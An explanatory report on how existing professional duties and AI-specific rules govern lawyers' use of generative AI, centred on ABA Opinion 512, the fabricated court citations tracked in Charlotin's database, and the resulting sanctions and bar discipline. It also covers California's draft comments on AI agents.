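# Governing AI through existing professional duties or through AI-specific rules

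## Professional duties and the two ways of applying them to AI

A licensed profession, such as law, medicine or engineering, is an occupation that the law closes to anyone without a license. A public body grants the license to applicants who complete a course of study and pass an examination. Licensees then owe continuing duties to clients or patients, to the public and, if they are lawyers, to the courts. Similarly, a government supervisor authorizes banks, brokers and insurers and holds them to standards of conduct. Together, these obligations make up the professional duty framework, and they apply whatever tools the professional or firm uses.

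Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, reached ordinary offices in late 2022. Regulators could either apply existing professional duties, explaining what competence or supervision requires of someone who works with AI, or write AI-specific rules, meaning binding rules or statutes triggered by the use of AI. Most professional regulators have chosen to apply existing duties.

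### Licensing and discipline

In the American legal profession, for example, the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, drafts model rules of conduct but cannot impose them. A commission the ABA created in 1977 spent six years on the current set, according to the ABA's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*. Each state adopts the model with whatever changes it likes, usually by order of its highest court. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005) are one such version, and their preamble places ultimate authority over lawyers largely in the courts. Physicians and engineers answer instead to state licensing boards, which legislatures create. These boards commonly write regulations, grant licenses and hear complaints themselves.

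Discipline usually starts with a complaint from a client, a judge or another professional. In Nevada, for example, lawyers for the state bar brought *In the Matter of Discipline of Glen Lerner*. A hearing panel recommended a public reprimand for helping someone practice law without authorization, and the Nevada Supreme Court reviewed the recommendation automatically and issued the reprimand. Heavier penalties range from suspension to loss of the license. In Minnesota, the sanction depends on how willful and serious the violation was and on whether the lawyer has violated the rules before.

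Two features of this system matter for AI. First, discipline does not compensate anyone. Under the Minnesota Supreme Court's rules, a violation does not in itself give a client grounds to sue, though it may serve as evidence in a malpractice case. Second, nobody inspects most of the work. The rules rely on voluntary compliance, then on the opinion of peers and the public, and only last on disciplinary proceedings.

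Finance differs in that the duty-holder, the person or firm that a regulator can discipline, is usually the firm. Customers deal with an institution, and the supervisor examines and penalizes that institution. Individual brokers and advisers may also hold registrations that a regulator can revoke, and some countries make named senior managers answerable for the part of the business they run. The firm meets many of its obligations through written procedures, internal audit and, in banks, model risk management, which is the testing and oversight of the quantitative models a bank relies on.

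### Competence, supervision, confidentiality and candor

The duty of competence requires professionals to have and use the knowledge and care that their work demands. Minnesota's official rule for lawyers, published by the Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 1.1 Competence*, calls for the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation "reasonably necessary for the representation." A lawyer who has only drafted wills may take on a tax dispute, but must study the field first or bring in a colleague who knows it. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.1*, a lawyer owes clients the skill and care that other lawyers generally give in similar matters. This is close to what courts in malpractice suits call the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful member of the profession would do in the same circumstances. Such a standard can change with professional practice even when the rule's wording stays the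 same. Once careful lawyers routinely check AI drafts in a certain way, a lawyer who skips the check falls below the standard.

The duty of supervision makes licensees answerable for work that other people do for them. If a law firm sends client files to an outside company for scanning, its lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the company handles the files as a lawyer would have to. A comment to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* advises lawyers to allow for the fact that such helpers have no legal training and face no professional discipline, which describes software fairly well too. The rule's conditions for liability fit software less well, because software that acts in seconds may leave a supervisor no time to intervene. A lawyer answers for a helper's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered or ratified it or, as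 a partner or supervisor, learned of it in time to avoid or limit the harm and did nothing.

Humiston (2026), in *Confidentiality 101*, a column carried by Minnesota's lawyer-discipline office, reminds lawyers that everything relating to the representation of a client is confidential. A lawyer therefore may not answer an angry online review with details of the case, according to an opinion in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2016). Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, a lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to client information. According to the comment, what is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without further safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost. If information leaks despite reasonable efforts, the lawyer has not violated that part of the rule. Pasting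 a client's file into a public chatbot involves both the duty not to disclose information and the duty to protect it.

Candor is the lawyer's obligation not to mislead a court. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985) forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal, or to leave an earlier false statement of material fact or law uncorrected. A lawyer who tells a judge that the client was abroad on the day of an accident, and later finds a receipt proving otherwise, must correct the record. The word "knowingly" limits the rule. Minnesota defines the word as actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer from the circumstances. A lawyer who unsuspectingly files a brief citing a case that a chatbot invented has misled the court, but perhaps not knowingly, so the disciplinary authority may have to rely on the duty of competence instead.

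Physicians and engineers have their own versions of the duties of competence, supervision and confidentiality. For example, an engineer must have direct control over the work on a design, known as responsible charge, before sealing it.

### From hotline advice to statute

Regulators can explain or change these duties through instruments that differ greatly in force. The weakest is informal guidance, such as a column like Humiston's or the telephone hotline that the same office runs for lawyers with ethics questions. An advisory opinion, in which a professional body gives its view of how existing rules apply to a question, carries more weight but is not binding. For example, an opinion in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes dismisses the ABA's formal opinion on lawyers' Listserv posts as "overly restrictive" for the state, because Minnesota's confidentiality rule has a clause, absent from the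 ABA model, that lets a lawyer reveal certain harmless, unprivileged information.

Comments, the explanatory notes attached to each conduct rule, carry more authority than advisory opinions. The rule text carries more still, and a court or board can enforce it. A statute is stronger than any of these. It can also impose duties on those who hold no license, such as the company that builds the software, which a bar or medical board generally cannot do.

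In 2012 the ABA made the legal profession's best-known adaptation to technology by amending its comment on competence to say that lawyers "should keep abreast" of the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The title of LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* gives a later tally. Many lawyers know this as a duty, and Minnesota's comment has the same wording. But the Minnesota Supreme Court includes comments only for convenience, repeated in 2022 that it had neither approved nor adopted them, and prints them beneath a statement that they add no obligations. The wording of comments is also an unreliable guide to their force. Raymond's *No Comment*, a textual analysis of the ABA's comments, found that they mix mandatory and advisory language inconsistently and that lawyers widely misunderstand their role. Minnesota's comment on supervision, for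 example, states what a lawyer "must" do for assistants.

An AI-specific rule is a binding rule that is triggered by the use of AI. An advisory opinion devoted entirely to chatbots still only adapts an existing duty, because a disciplinary authority can charge a lawyer only under the rule that the opinion interprets. A statute that requires clinics to tell patients when software wrote a message is AI-specific, because it applies only when AI is used. Many cases are less clear. An opinion that lists the steps a careful lawyer takes with AI will shape what tribunals regard as reasonable, and after a few years ignoring it may be as risky as ignoring a rule. A court may also amend its rules because of AI without mentioning AI in them. Under the definition used here, such a rule is a general duty.

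### Rules, standards and the law of the horse

Legal theorists debated this choice long before it arose for AI. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives an economic account of it, in which a rule has its content fixed in advance ("do not drive above 55 miles per hour"), while a standard gets its content afterward, when a judge or board applies it to something a person has already done ("drive with reasonable care"). Most professional conduct "rules" are standards in this sense. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone must work out the right answer beforehand, while standards usually take more effort to use, because each person has to guess what they require and each tribunal has to decide it again.

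A simple inequality captures the trade. Let *F* be the extra cost of drafting a detailed rule, *c* the extra cost of working out what a standard requires each time someone has to apply it, and *n* the number of times the question comes up before the rule goes out of date. The rule is cheaper when

*n* × *c* > *F*.

Suppose a rule costs $500,000 more to draft than a standard, and lawyers lose $50 worth of time per decision working out what the standard requires. The rule pays for itself after 10,000 decisions. Lawyers decide whether to put a client's document into an AI tool far more often than that, which favors a rule. But if the tools change so much within a year that the drafters must start again, *n* shrinks and the standard looks better. The inequality leaves out the harm from mistakes, which Kaplow also considers, since a rule may catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow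 adds that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to do it, so a sole practitioner with no compliance department may gain more from a clear rule than a large firm does.

Whether a duty is general or AI-specific is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. The requirement to keep client money in a separate account is a general duty, yet it is quite precise. A statute that told physicians to use AI "responsibly" would be AI-specific but would settle almost nothing in advance. An advisory opinion falls between a rule and a standard because it makes a standard easier to interpret but leaves the regulator free to change its mind.

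*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), a talk at a conference on internet law, makes the classic argument against tailoring law to a technology. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, recalled a law school dean who was proud that his school taught no course on "the law of the horse." Many cases concern the sale of horses, injuries from their kicks, or the care that veterinarians give them, but students understand those cases by learning contract and tort. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computer networks. He added that he knew little about them and that "what I do know will be outdated in five years." Lawmakers had not yet matched copyright law to the photocopier, he argued, so they had little hope of matching it to a technology that was changing much faster. He advised them to develop sound general law and then apply it to networks.

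Easterbrook thought lawmakers should still clarify existing rights that new technology had made unclear, and that they should prefer first choices that are easy to reverse. An ethics opinion on AI fits that advice closely. His argument applies less well to the professions in another respect, because he expected the affected parties to bargain around the law's mistakes, whereas states license professionals largely because clients and patients cannot judge the work they are buying.

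Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that existing rules depend on conditions that a technology can remove. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop, where the seller can see that a customer is a child, but fails online, where the seller cannot see the customer. Lessig identified four constraints on behavior, which are law, social norms, markets and "architecture," the physical or technical design of the setting. When the architecture changes, lawmakers may rewrite the law or act on the architecture, for example by encouraging browsers that signal when the user is a minor.

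Lessig's point applies to supervision. The duty developed around assistants who work at human speed, can explain what they did, and worry about losing their jobs. A polished draft from such a person was some evidence of care. None of this holds for AI output, so a supervisor who follows the old routine faithfully may get much less protection from it. A regulator could respond by rewriting the duty, or by requiring that the software wait for a licensee's approval before it files or sends anything.

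Technology-neutral law, which states the required conduct or result without naming a tool, has the strengths and weaknesses of both positions. It needs no definition of AI, so a vendor cannot avoid it by relabeling a product, and it treats a professional's careless error the same way whether it was made by hand or with a machine. But it is vague when people most want direction, and it tends to become clear only through cases, after someone has been harmed.

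The best argument for adapting existing duties is that licensees who must answer for their work, whatever produced it, have a reason to choose tools carefully and check them. They have that reason from the first day, without waiting for new legislation. The best argument for AI-specific rules is that this depends on there being a licensee, a point at which the licensee can check, and some chance that the checking works. If any of these is missing, applying the old duty more strictly will not supply it, and only new law can make someone else responsible or require another safeguard.

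### When no professional stands in between

Those assumptions are least likely to hold for agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps toward a goal with little or no human prompting. When a chatbot drafts a payment demand, the lawyer has a natural chance to read it before sending it. An agent told to deal with the same unpaid invoice might look up the debtor, write the demand, email it and schedule a follow-up. The lawyer might see the result only afterward, if at all.

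When no licensee is involved, the work may be unauthorized practice, which is doing work that the law reserves for licensees without holding a license. States justify the prohibition as protection against unqualified providers, but they define the reserved work differently and often badly. According to a Texas comment in the University of Houston Law Center's *Law Firms and Associations*, many definitions are "so broad as to be meaningless" and amount to whatever lawyers traditionally do. A comment to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.5 Unauthorized Practice of Law; Multijurisdictional Practice of Law* allows a lawyer to delegate tasks to paraprofessionals if the lawyer supervises the work and stays responsible for it. A legal document produced by software may therefore be lawful when it comes from a law office but legally doubtful when a company sells the same document directly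 to the public.

Whether a given arrangement works, under old duties or new rules, turns on four questions:

1. Who is the duty-holder? A regulator needs a person or firm it can discipline, and the company that built the AI is often outside its reach.
2. What act satisfies the duty? Reading every line, testing a sample and choosing a reputable vendor are all "reasonable efforts" of a sort, at very different cost.
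3. Who would notice a breach? An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a suspicious citation, while a patient may never learn that a prescription was wrong.
4. What remains if no licensee reviews the output? There may be a firm that answers for the result, a record that someone can audit, insurance that pays for the harm, or nothing.

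## ABA Opinion 512 and the fabricated court citations

AI errors are easier to see in law than in most professions because they end up in public court files. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion on what the model conduct rules require of lawyers who use generative AI, and added no new duties. Lawyers had already been filing briefs with citations to nonexistent cases for more than a year, and many have done so since. These false citations are therefore a fair test of how well the existing duties work when lawyers use AI.

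### The duties in Opinion 512

The duty of competence in Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to reasonably understand what the particular AI tool they use can and cannot do, and to keep that understanding current as the tool changes. They do not have to become AI experts. How much of the tool's output they must check, according to Opinion 512, "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task." For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of 500 leases need not necessarily read them all after reading a small batch, comparing it with the tool's summaries and finding them accurate. Less checking may also be enough when the lawyer only wants ideas, or knows from experience that a tool built for legal work is reliable. But lawyers may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgment, such as advising a client.

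Client consent matters most under Model Rule 1.6, on confidentiality. Some AI tools learn from what users type and may reproduce parts of it in answers to other people. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's matter into such a tool. The committee also worried about leaks inside a firm, since a shared tool could pass facts from one client's file to a colleague working for another client. To get informed consent, the lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information would go into it and how someone might use that information against the client. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who enters nothing about the client and asks only for common ways to cross-examine an accident expert needs no consent. Lawyers should know the terms of use and privacy policy of any AI tool they use.

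Under Model Rule 1.4, on communication, lawyers have no general obligation to tell clients that they use AI. They must do so if the client asks or the engagement terms require it, and they must consult the client when the AI's output will influence an important decision. For example, a lawyer who relies on an AI prediction of the verdict when advising a client to settle would have to disclose that reliance.

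The committee gave lawyers much less discretion over how to check court filings. Model Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims, and Model Rule 3.3 requires candor. To comply with them, a lawyer must review AI output, including citations, before filing it and correct any misstatement of law or fact, any misleading argument and any failure to mention controlling authority. The lawyer therefore has to check all 20 citations in a brief, even though sampling is allowed in a review of 500 leases.

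Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover supervision. Managing lawyers "must establish clear policies regarding the law firm's permissible use of GAI," and supervisors must train lawyers and staff and make reasonable efforts to see that they comply. A firm that uses an outside vendor's software should find out how the vendor stores and protects client data, much as it would before hiring a scanning company.

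Model Rule 1.5 lets lawyers charge only reasonable fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. The lawyer usually cannot bill a client for learning to use the tool. A flat fee may also become unreasonable if the tool cuts a task from a day to an hour.

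Because the opinion is only advisory, US federal judges who want to punish a false citation usually turn to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Rule 11 also predates generative AI, and it covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers.

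### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known breach came a year before the opinion, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to a motion to dismiss. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists at least six nonexistent cases in their filing, with invented quotations. Such plausible but false AI output is called a hallucination. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

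In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel relied on the wording of Rule 11, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). His finding of bad faith rested more on the lawyers' evasions after the problem came up than on the original mistake.

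### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris business school, started his database in April 2025, when he realized how little data there was on hallucinations in court. It lists decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

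Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of this twentyfold growth came from Charlotin adding older decisions.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, and counted the American entries.

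| United States entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Self-represented parties | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to October 12 | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyer entries marked as having a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a sum of money to pay | 158 |
| Median sum | $3,000 |

About two-thirds of all cases come from the United States, partly because its court records are easier to search. The rest come from dozens of other countries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate list for Britain, reached 100 cases in October, counting both suspected and confirmed ones.

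Self-represented parties account for 59 percent of the American entries. They hold no license, so a bar cannot discipline them, and Opinion 512 does not apply to them. In most of the recorded cases, therefore, the person who filed the citations has no professional duties, and only the court's own rules apply.

The growth in cases may have ended. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline. But the latest figures will probably rise, because he seems to have been still adding older decisions. The database grew by about 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 it then held for the whole fourth quarter.

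Invented citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). A nonexistent case takes a minute to expose, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. A fall in the count could therefore partly reflect a shift toward errors that are harder to catch.

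### Why the count is not a rate

It is tempting to read these figures as a measure of how often lawyers fail to check AI output. They cannot be that. Let *C* be the number of cases that enter the database for a given quarter. Then

*C* = *N* × *a* × *f* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of court filings, *a* is the share that people prepared with AI, *f* is the share of those that contained hallucinated material when filed, and *d* is the chance that somebody noticed, the court wrote about it and Charlotin found the decision. The quantity that would show whether the duty to check is working is *f*. Only *C* is known with any precision.

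AI use is rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students whom firms hire for the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year before. Suppose *a* rose by the same proportion, a fifth, between the first and third quarters of 2026. If *N* and *d* stayed the same, the 19 percent fall in cases would mean that *f* had dropped by about a third. But if *d* had also fallen by 30 percent because judges had grown tired of the subject, *f* would have barely moved.

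The share of fake citations that gets detected has probably risen a great deal, since few lawyers looked for them in early 2023 and many do now. Charlotin has interpreted his own numbers in different ways. In July 2025, with 206 cases on the list, he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more." By November 2026 he was telling Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. Both statements can be true, because the number of undetected errors is unknown and the number of filings is enormous.

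*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 American hallucination cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. This is reasonable evidence that fake citations have not overrun the courts. But it is far too low as an error rate for AI users, because most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI, and nobody checked the citations in most of them.

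*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) shows what a proper measurement would take. It audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about the papers, and conservatively estimated that those from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of the errors. Courts could commission the same kind of audit on a random sample of briefs. According to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), Oliver Roberts has made a more modest proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would improve *C* but leave *f* unknown.

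### Error rates of legal research tools

How often the tools go wrong also helps show how much checking a careful lawyer owes. The standard reference is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh 2025), a Stanford study that first circulated in 2024. It tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a library of real documents and then have a language model write an answer from the results. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the products hallucinated in between 17 and 33 percent of their answers, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4, a general model working without the legal library. Most of the hallucinated answers would not have put an invented case into a brief, but they could easily have put in a wrong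 proposition.

Most of the legal tech vendors whose marketing Charlotin has tracked overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the Stanford figures are out of date because the vendors have replaced the versions the researchers tested. It also cites *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted ..."

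Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a newer test. Researchers gave several general models the same set of about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations against two case-law databases. GPT-4o had improved substantially on GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57 percent of its citations, a statistically significant step backward. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. This is consistent with Charlotin's explanation for the fall in cases, because he was describing filings from 2026, when many lawyers had moved to later models or to tools that look cases up.

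If each citation in a draft has a 6.57 percent chance of being false, independently of the rest, a draft with 20 citations has about a 74 percent chance (1 − 0.9343²⁰) of containing at least one false citation. Errors probably cluster, which would lower the figure somewhat. Spot checks help little, because a lawyer who looks up five of 20 citations, one of which is fake, has only a one in four chance of finding it. The committee was right to allow sampling for lease summaries but not for court filings.

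### Sanctions and discipline

The judge in the case is normally the first to act, and the usual penalty is small. Only 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers in Vaquill's count list a sum of money, which may include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The largest is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. Many judges now also order training. One judge, who wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

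A lawyer's conduct after the fake citations come to light affects the penalty a good deal. In Colorado in 2023, a lawyer named Crabill noticed fake citations before a hearing, did not alert the judge and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly established, which the judge called a coverup. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practicing before it for six months, as Toohey reported in *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*. The court thought lesser sanctions might have sufficed if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first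 corrected the brief.

Courts rarely penalize supervisors for fabricated citations. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge sanctioned a California lawyer, Lenden Webb, primarily for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed them. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes this as apparently a rare ground for sanctions. A firm that has done what Opinion 512 recommends may avoid sanctions altogether. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts a Delaware ruling from November 2026, *Leiske v. Kidd*, about a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had met its duty of supervision, with a written AI policy and training for over 200 people, but he still filed a brief that attributed invented quotations to real cases. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate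 descriptions. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

Professional discipline comes later and less often. In April 2026 the State Bar of California, which disciplines the state's lawyers, announced three cases together. In one, already settled, Sepideh Ardestani accepted 10 hours of training and a one-year suspension, of which she had to serve 30 days, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that she denied AI had caused the errors. Whether it did hardly matters under a general duty. A California appeals court reached the same conclusion in late 2025, when it imposed a $7,500 sanction and held the signing lawyer responsible for the brief whether or not he had used AI, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After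 Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

The other two matters were new charges, which prosecutors have to prove in the State Bar Court. According to the State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026), Steven Romeyn filed a brief full of false citations and quotations in a personal injury case. He told the court that he had not known AI had produced the initial template, and that he had verified "several" citations but not every one. Prosecutors charged him with a lack of diligence and with misrepresentation.

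A federal judge's standing order, which applied to every case before that judge, required anyone who used generative AI in a filing to attach a declaration disclosing its use and certifying that the filer had verified the content. Omid Khalifeh knew of the order, having filed proof of serving it on two defendants. According to the State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026) against him, he then filed a trademark brief without a declaration and cited a nonexistent case, *Shell Petroleum v. Republic of Costa Rica*. After the judge ordered him to comply, he declared under penalty of perjury that he had independently verified the brief, parts of which drew on Lexis+ AI. He also explained what the *Shell* case was about. Eight days later he withdrew the citation because he could not verify that the case existed. The judge imposed a $3,500 sanction in May 2025, and the State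 Bar filed the disciplinary charges ten months later.

Prosecutors relied mainly on the duties of competence and diligence, and on a California statute against dishonesty that they read as also covering a lawyer who was "grossly negligent in not knowing" that a citation was false. They did not charge either lawyer under the rule on candor toward the court, which applies only to knowing falsehoods. In California, at least, existing law was broad enough to cover a lawyer who had trusted an AI's output without checking it.

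The agency may not be able to pursue many such cases. As *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (Ham, 2026) points out, California lawyers must report court sanctions above $1,000 to the State Bar, so prosecutors should learn of many of these cases without searching. But the State Bar of California (2026) projected more than 24,000 incoming complaints for the fiscal year, while the staff of its prosecuting office kept shrinking. False citations are easy to prove, but prosecutors must divide their time between these cases and complaints about lawyers who steal from clients or abandon them.

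### Disclosure orders and Florida's signature rule

Some judges did not want to rely on the general duty, so they issued AI-specific rules. In May 2023, within days of the first news reports about *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked whatever it wrote. Other judges issued similar orders, including the one that Khalifeh ignored.

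The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for all its cases in late 2023 and dropped the proposal in June 2024. It told lawyers that existing rules required them to check their filings and that using AI would be no excuse. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 for false citations without needing the abandoned rule. The Ninth Circuit has used certification more narrowly, imposing a two-year requirement in *Lnu* on the sanctioned firm alone.

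In 2026, Florida's Supreme Court instead amended the state's court rules so that a signature on a pleading also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Fabricated AI citations are the obvious reason for the change, but the duty applies to whoever signs, whether or not they used AI. A lawyer therefore cannot plead ignorance of where a template came from, as Romeyn did. In Kaplow's terms, Florida has replaced part of a standard, "reasonable inquiry," with a rule. The change looks worth the effort because the text is short, the question comes up in nearly every brief, and the wording will not go out of date when the tools change. Courts can reach much the same result by interpretation. Ham notes that California judges in *Noland v. Land of the Free* warned lawyers that they must personally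 read and verify every citation they file.

There is no good evidence that the AI-specific orders work better than the general duty. Nobody appears to have compared false citations in courts with and without such orders, and the database cannot be used to make the comparison, since a judge who issues an order probably also looks harder for violations. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. All of these might still have prevented many errors.

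The two contested California cases show on a small scale what an order can add. Khalifeh was under one and Romeyn, by his own account, was not, yet both allegedly filed fabricated authority. The order did help the prosecutors, because it gave them a separate charge of knowingly disobeying a court and led Khalifeh to sign a detailed statement that they could prove false. An order may also warn self-represented parties, who make up most of the American entries and have probably never heard of Rule 11. But lawyers have to track requirements that vary by judge, and the burden of disclosure falls mainly on careful users because careless ones skip it.

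Defenders of the general duty reply that it was always clear and that some lawyers broke it. As Clio puts it, "We need lawyers to follow existing rules." They are right about the law, since nobody in these cases had a credible argument that citing an imaginary decision was allowed, and judges had ample power to punish it. But the reply is weaker as a defense of leaving things as they are, because people also break clear rules when compliance is tedious and detection is unlikely. Checking citations is tedious, and a fluent draft full of plausible case names makes checking them feel unnecessary. A new rule that merely repeats the old one does nothing about that, whether or not it mentions AI.

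Checking citations when a brief is filed might do more. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against real court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A court could run such software on every brief it receives, including those from self-represented parties, and return any that cite cases the software cannot find, before a judge or an opponent has spent time on them. This would have stopped the *Mata* brief on the day it was filed, but it would have missed the Delaware lawyer's errors because his cases were all real. Someone still has to read the cited decision to catch errors like his.

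## California and Florida bar rules on AI agents

An AI agent may sort a lawyer's email, move appointments or write to a client, and much of this work is less visible than a false citation in a court file. In 2025 and 2026 the California and Florida bars both considered what lawyers owe when software does such work for them, and both started from existing duties. In September 2026 California's legislature added an AI-specific statute, so the two approaches can now be compared within one state.

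### The California Supreme Court's letter and what followed

The State Bar of California issued nonbinding guidance on generative AI in November 2023. On August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court, in a letter from its executive officer, directed the State Bar to consider moving the guidance's principles into the comments on the state's conduct rules, so that more lawyers would know them. The court also directed it to consider adding comments on newer developments, including "agentic AI," but did not ask for a new rule.

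A working group of the California State Bar's Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC) watched live demonstrations of AI agents. In March 2026, COPRAC published draft comments on six rules, covering competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, candor, and the supervision of lawyers and other staff. In May, the State Bar's trustees approved a new Practical Guidance to replace the 2023 version. In June, COPRAC revised three of the six draft comments and invited a second round of public responses, which closed on August 6. The State Bar had apparently not adopted a final version of the comments by early December 2026.

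All of these proposals change only the comments, not the rule text, as Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. Under California's Rule 1.0, comments guide interpretation but are not a basis for discipline. LawNext (2026) therefore overstated the force of the March drafts when it reported that they would make AI obligations "part of the enforceable rules."

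### From verifying any output to professional judgment

The March comment on Rule 1.1, the competence rule, said a lawyer must "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext pointed out that this wording had no exception for routine or low-stakes work. The June version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead calls for professional judgment over all aspects of using technology, including inputs and outputs. It keeps a strict duty to verify only for legal authorities the lawyer cites to a court, a client or anyone else.

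Suppose a lawyer has an AI tool build a timeline from 3,000 pages of medical records. Read literally, the March comment would have required the lawyer to check every entry against the records. Under the June comment, the lawyer decides how much to check, perhaps every entry about the injury and a sample of the rest. The lawyer must also consider the input, such as whether the tool received the complete records. But if the lawyer cites a case in a letter to the insurance company, someone must confirm that the case exists and supports the point. Opinion 512 similarly distinguished summaries from court filings.

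| Draft comment | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1.1, competence | Review and verify any output used for a client | Exercise judgment over all aspects of use; verify cited authorities |
| Rule 1.4, communication | Inform the client if AI use poses a significant risk or materially affects the representation | Keep evaluating what to communicate, in light of the circumstances |
| Rule 1.6, confidentiality | Exposing information to AI "reveals" it if that creates a material risk of improper access, retention or use | The risk of improper use must be substantial; lawyers weigh data retention, model training, security and outside access |

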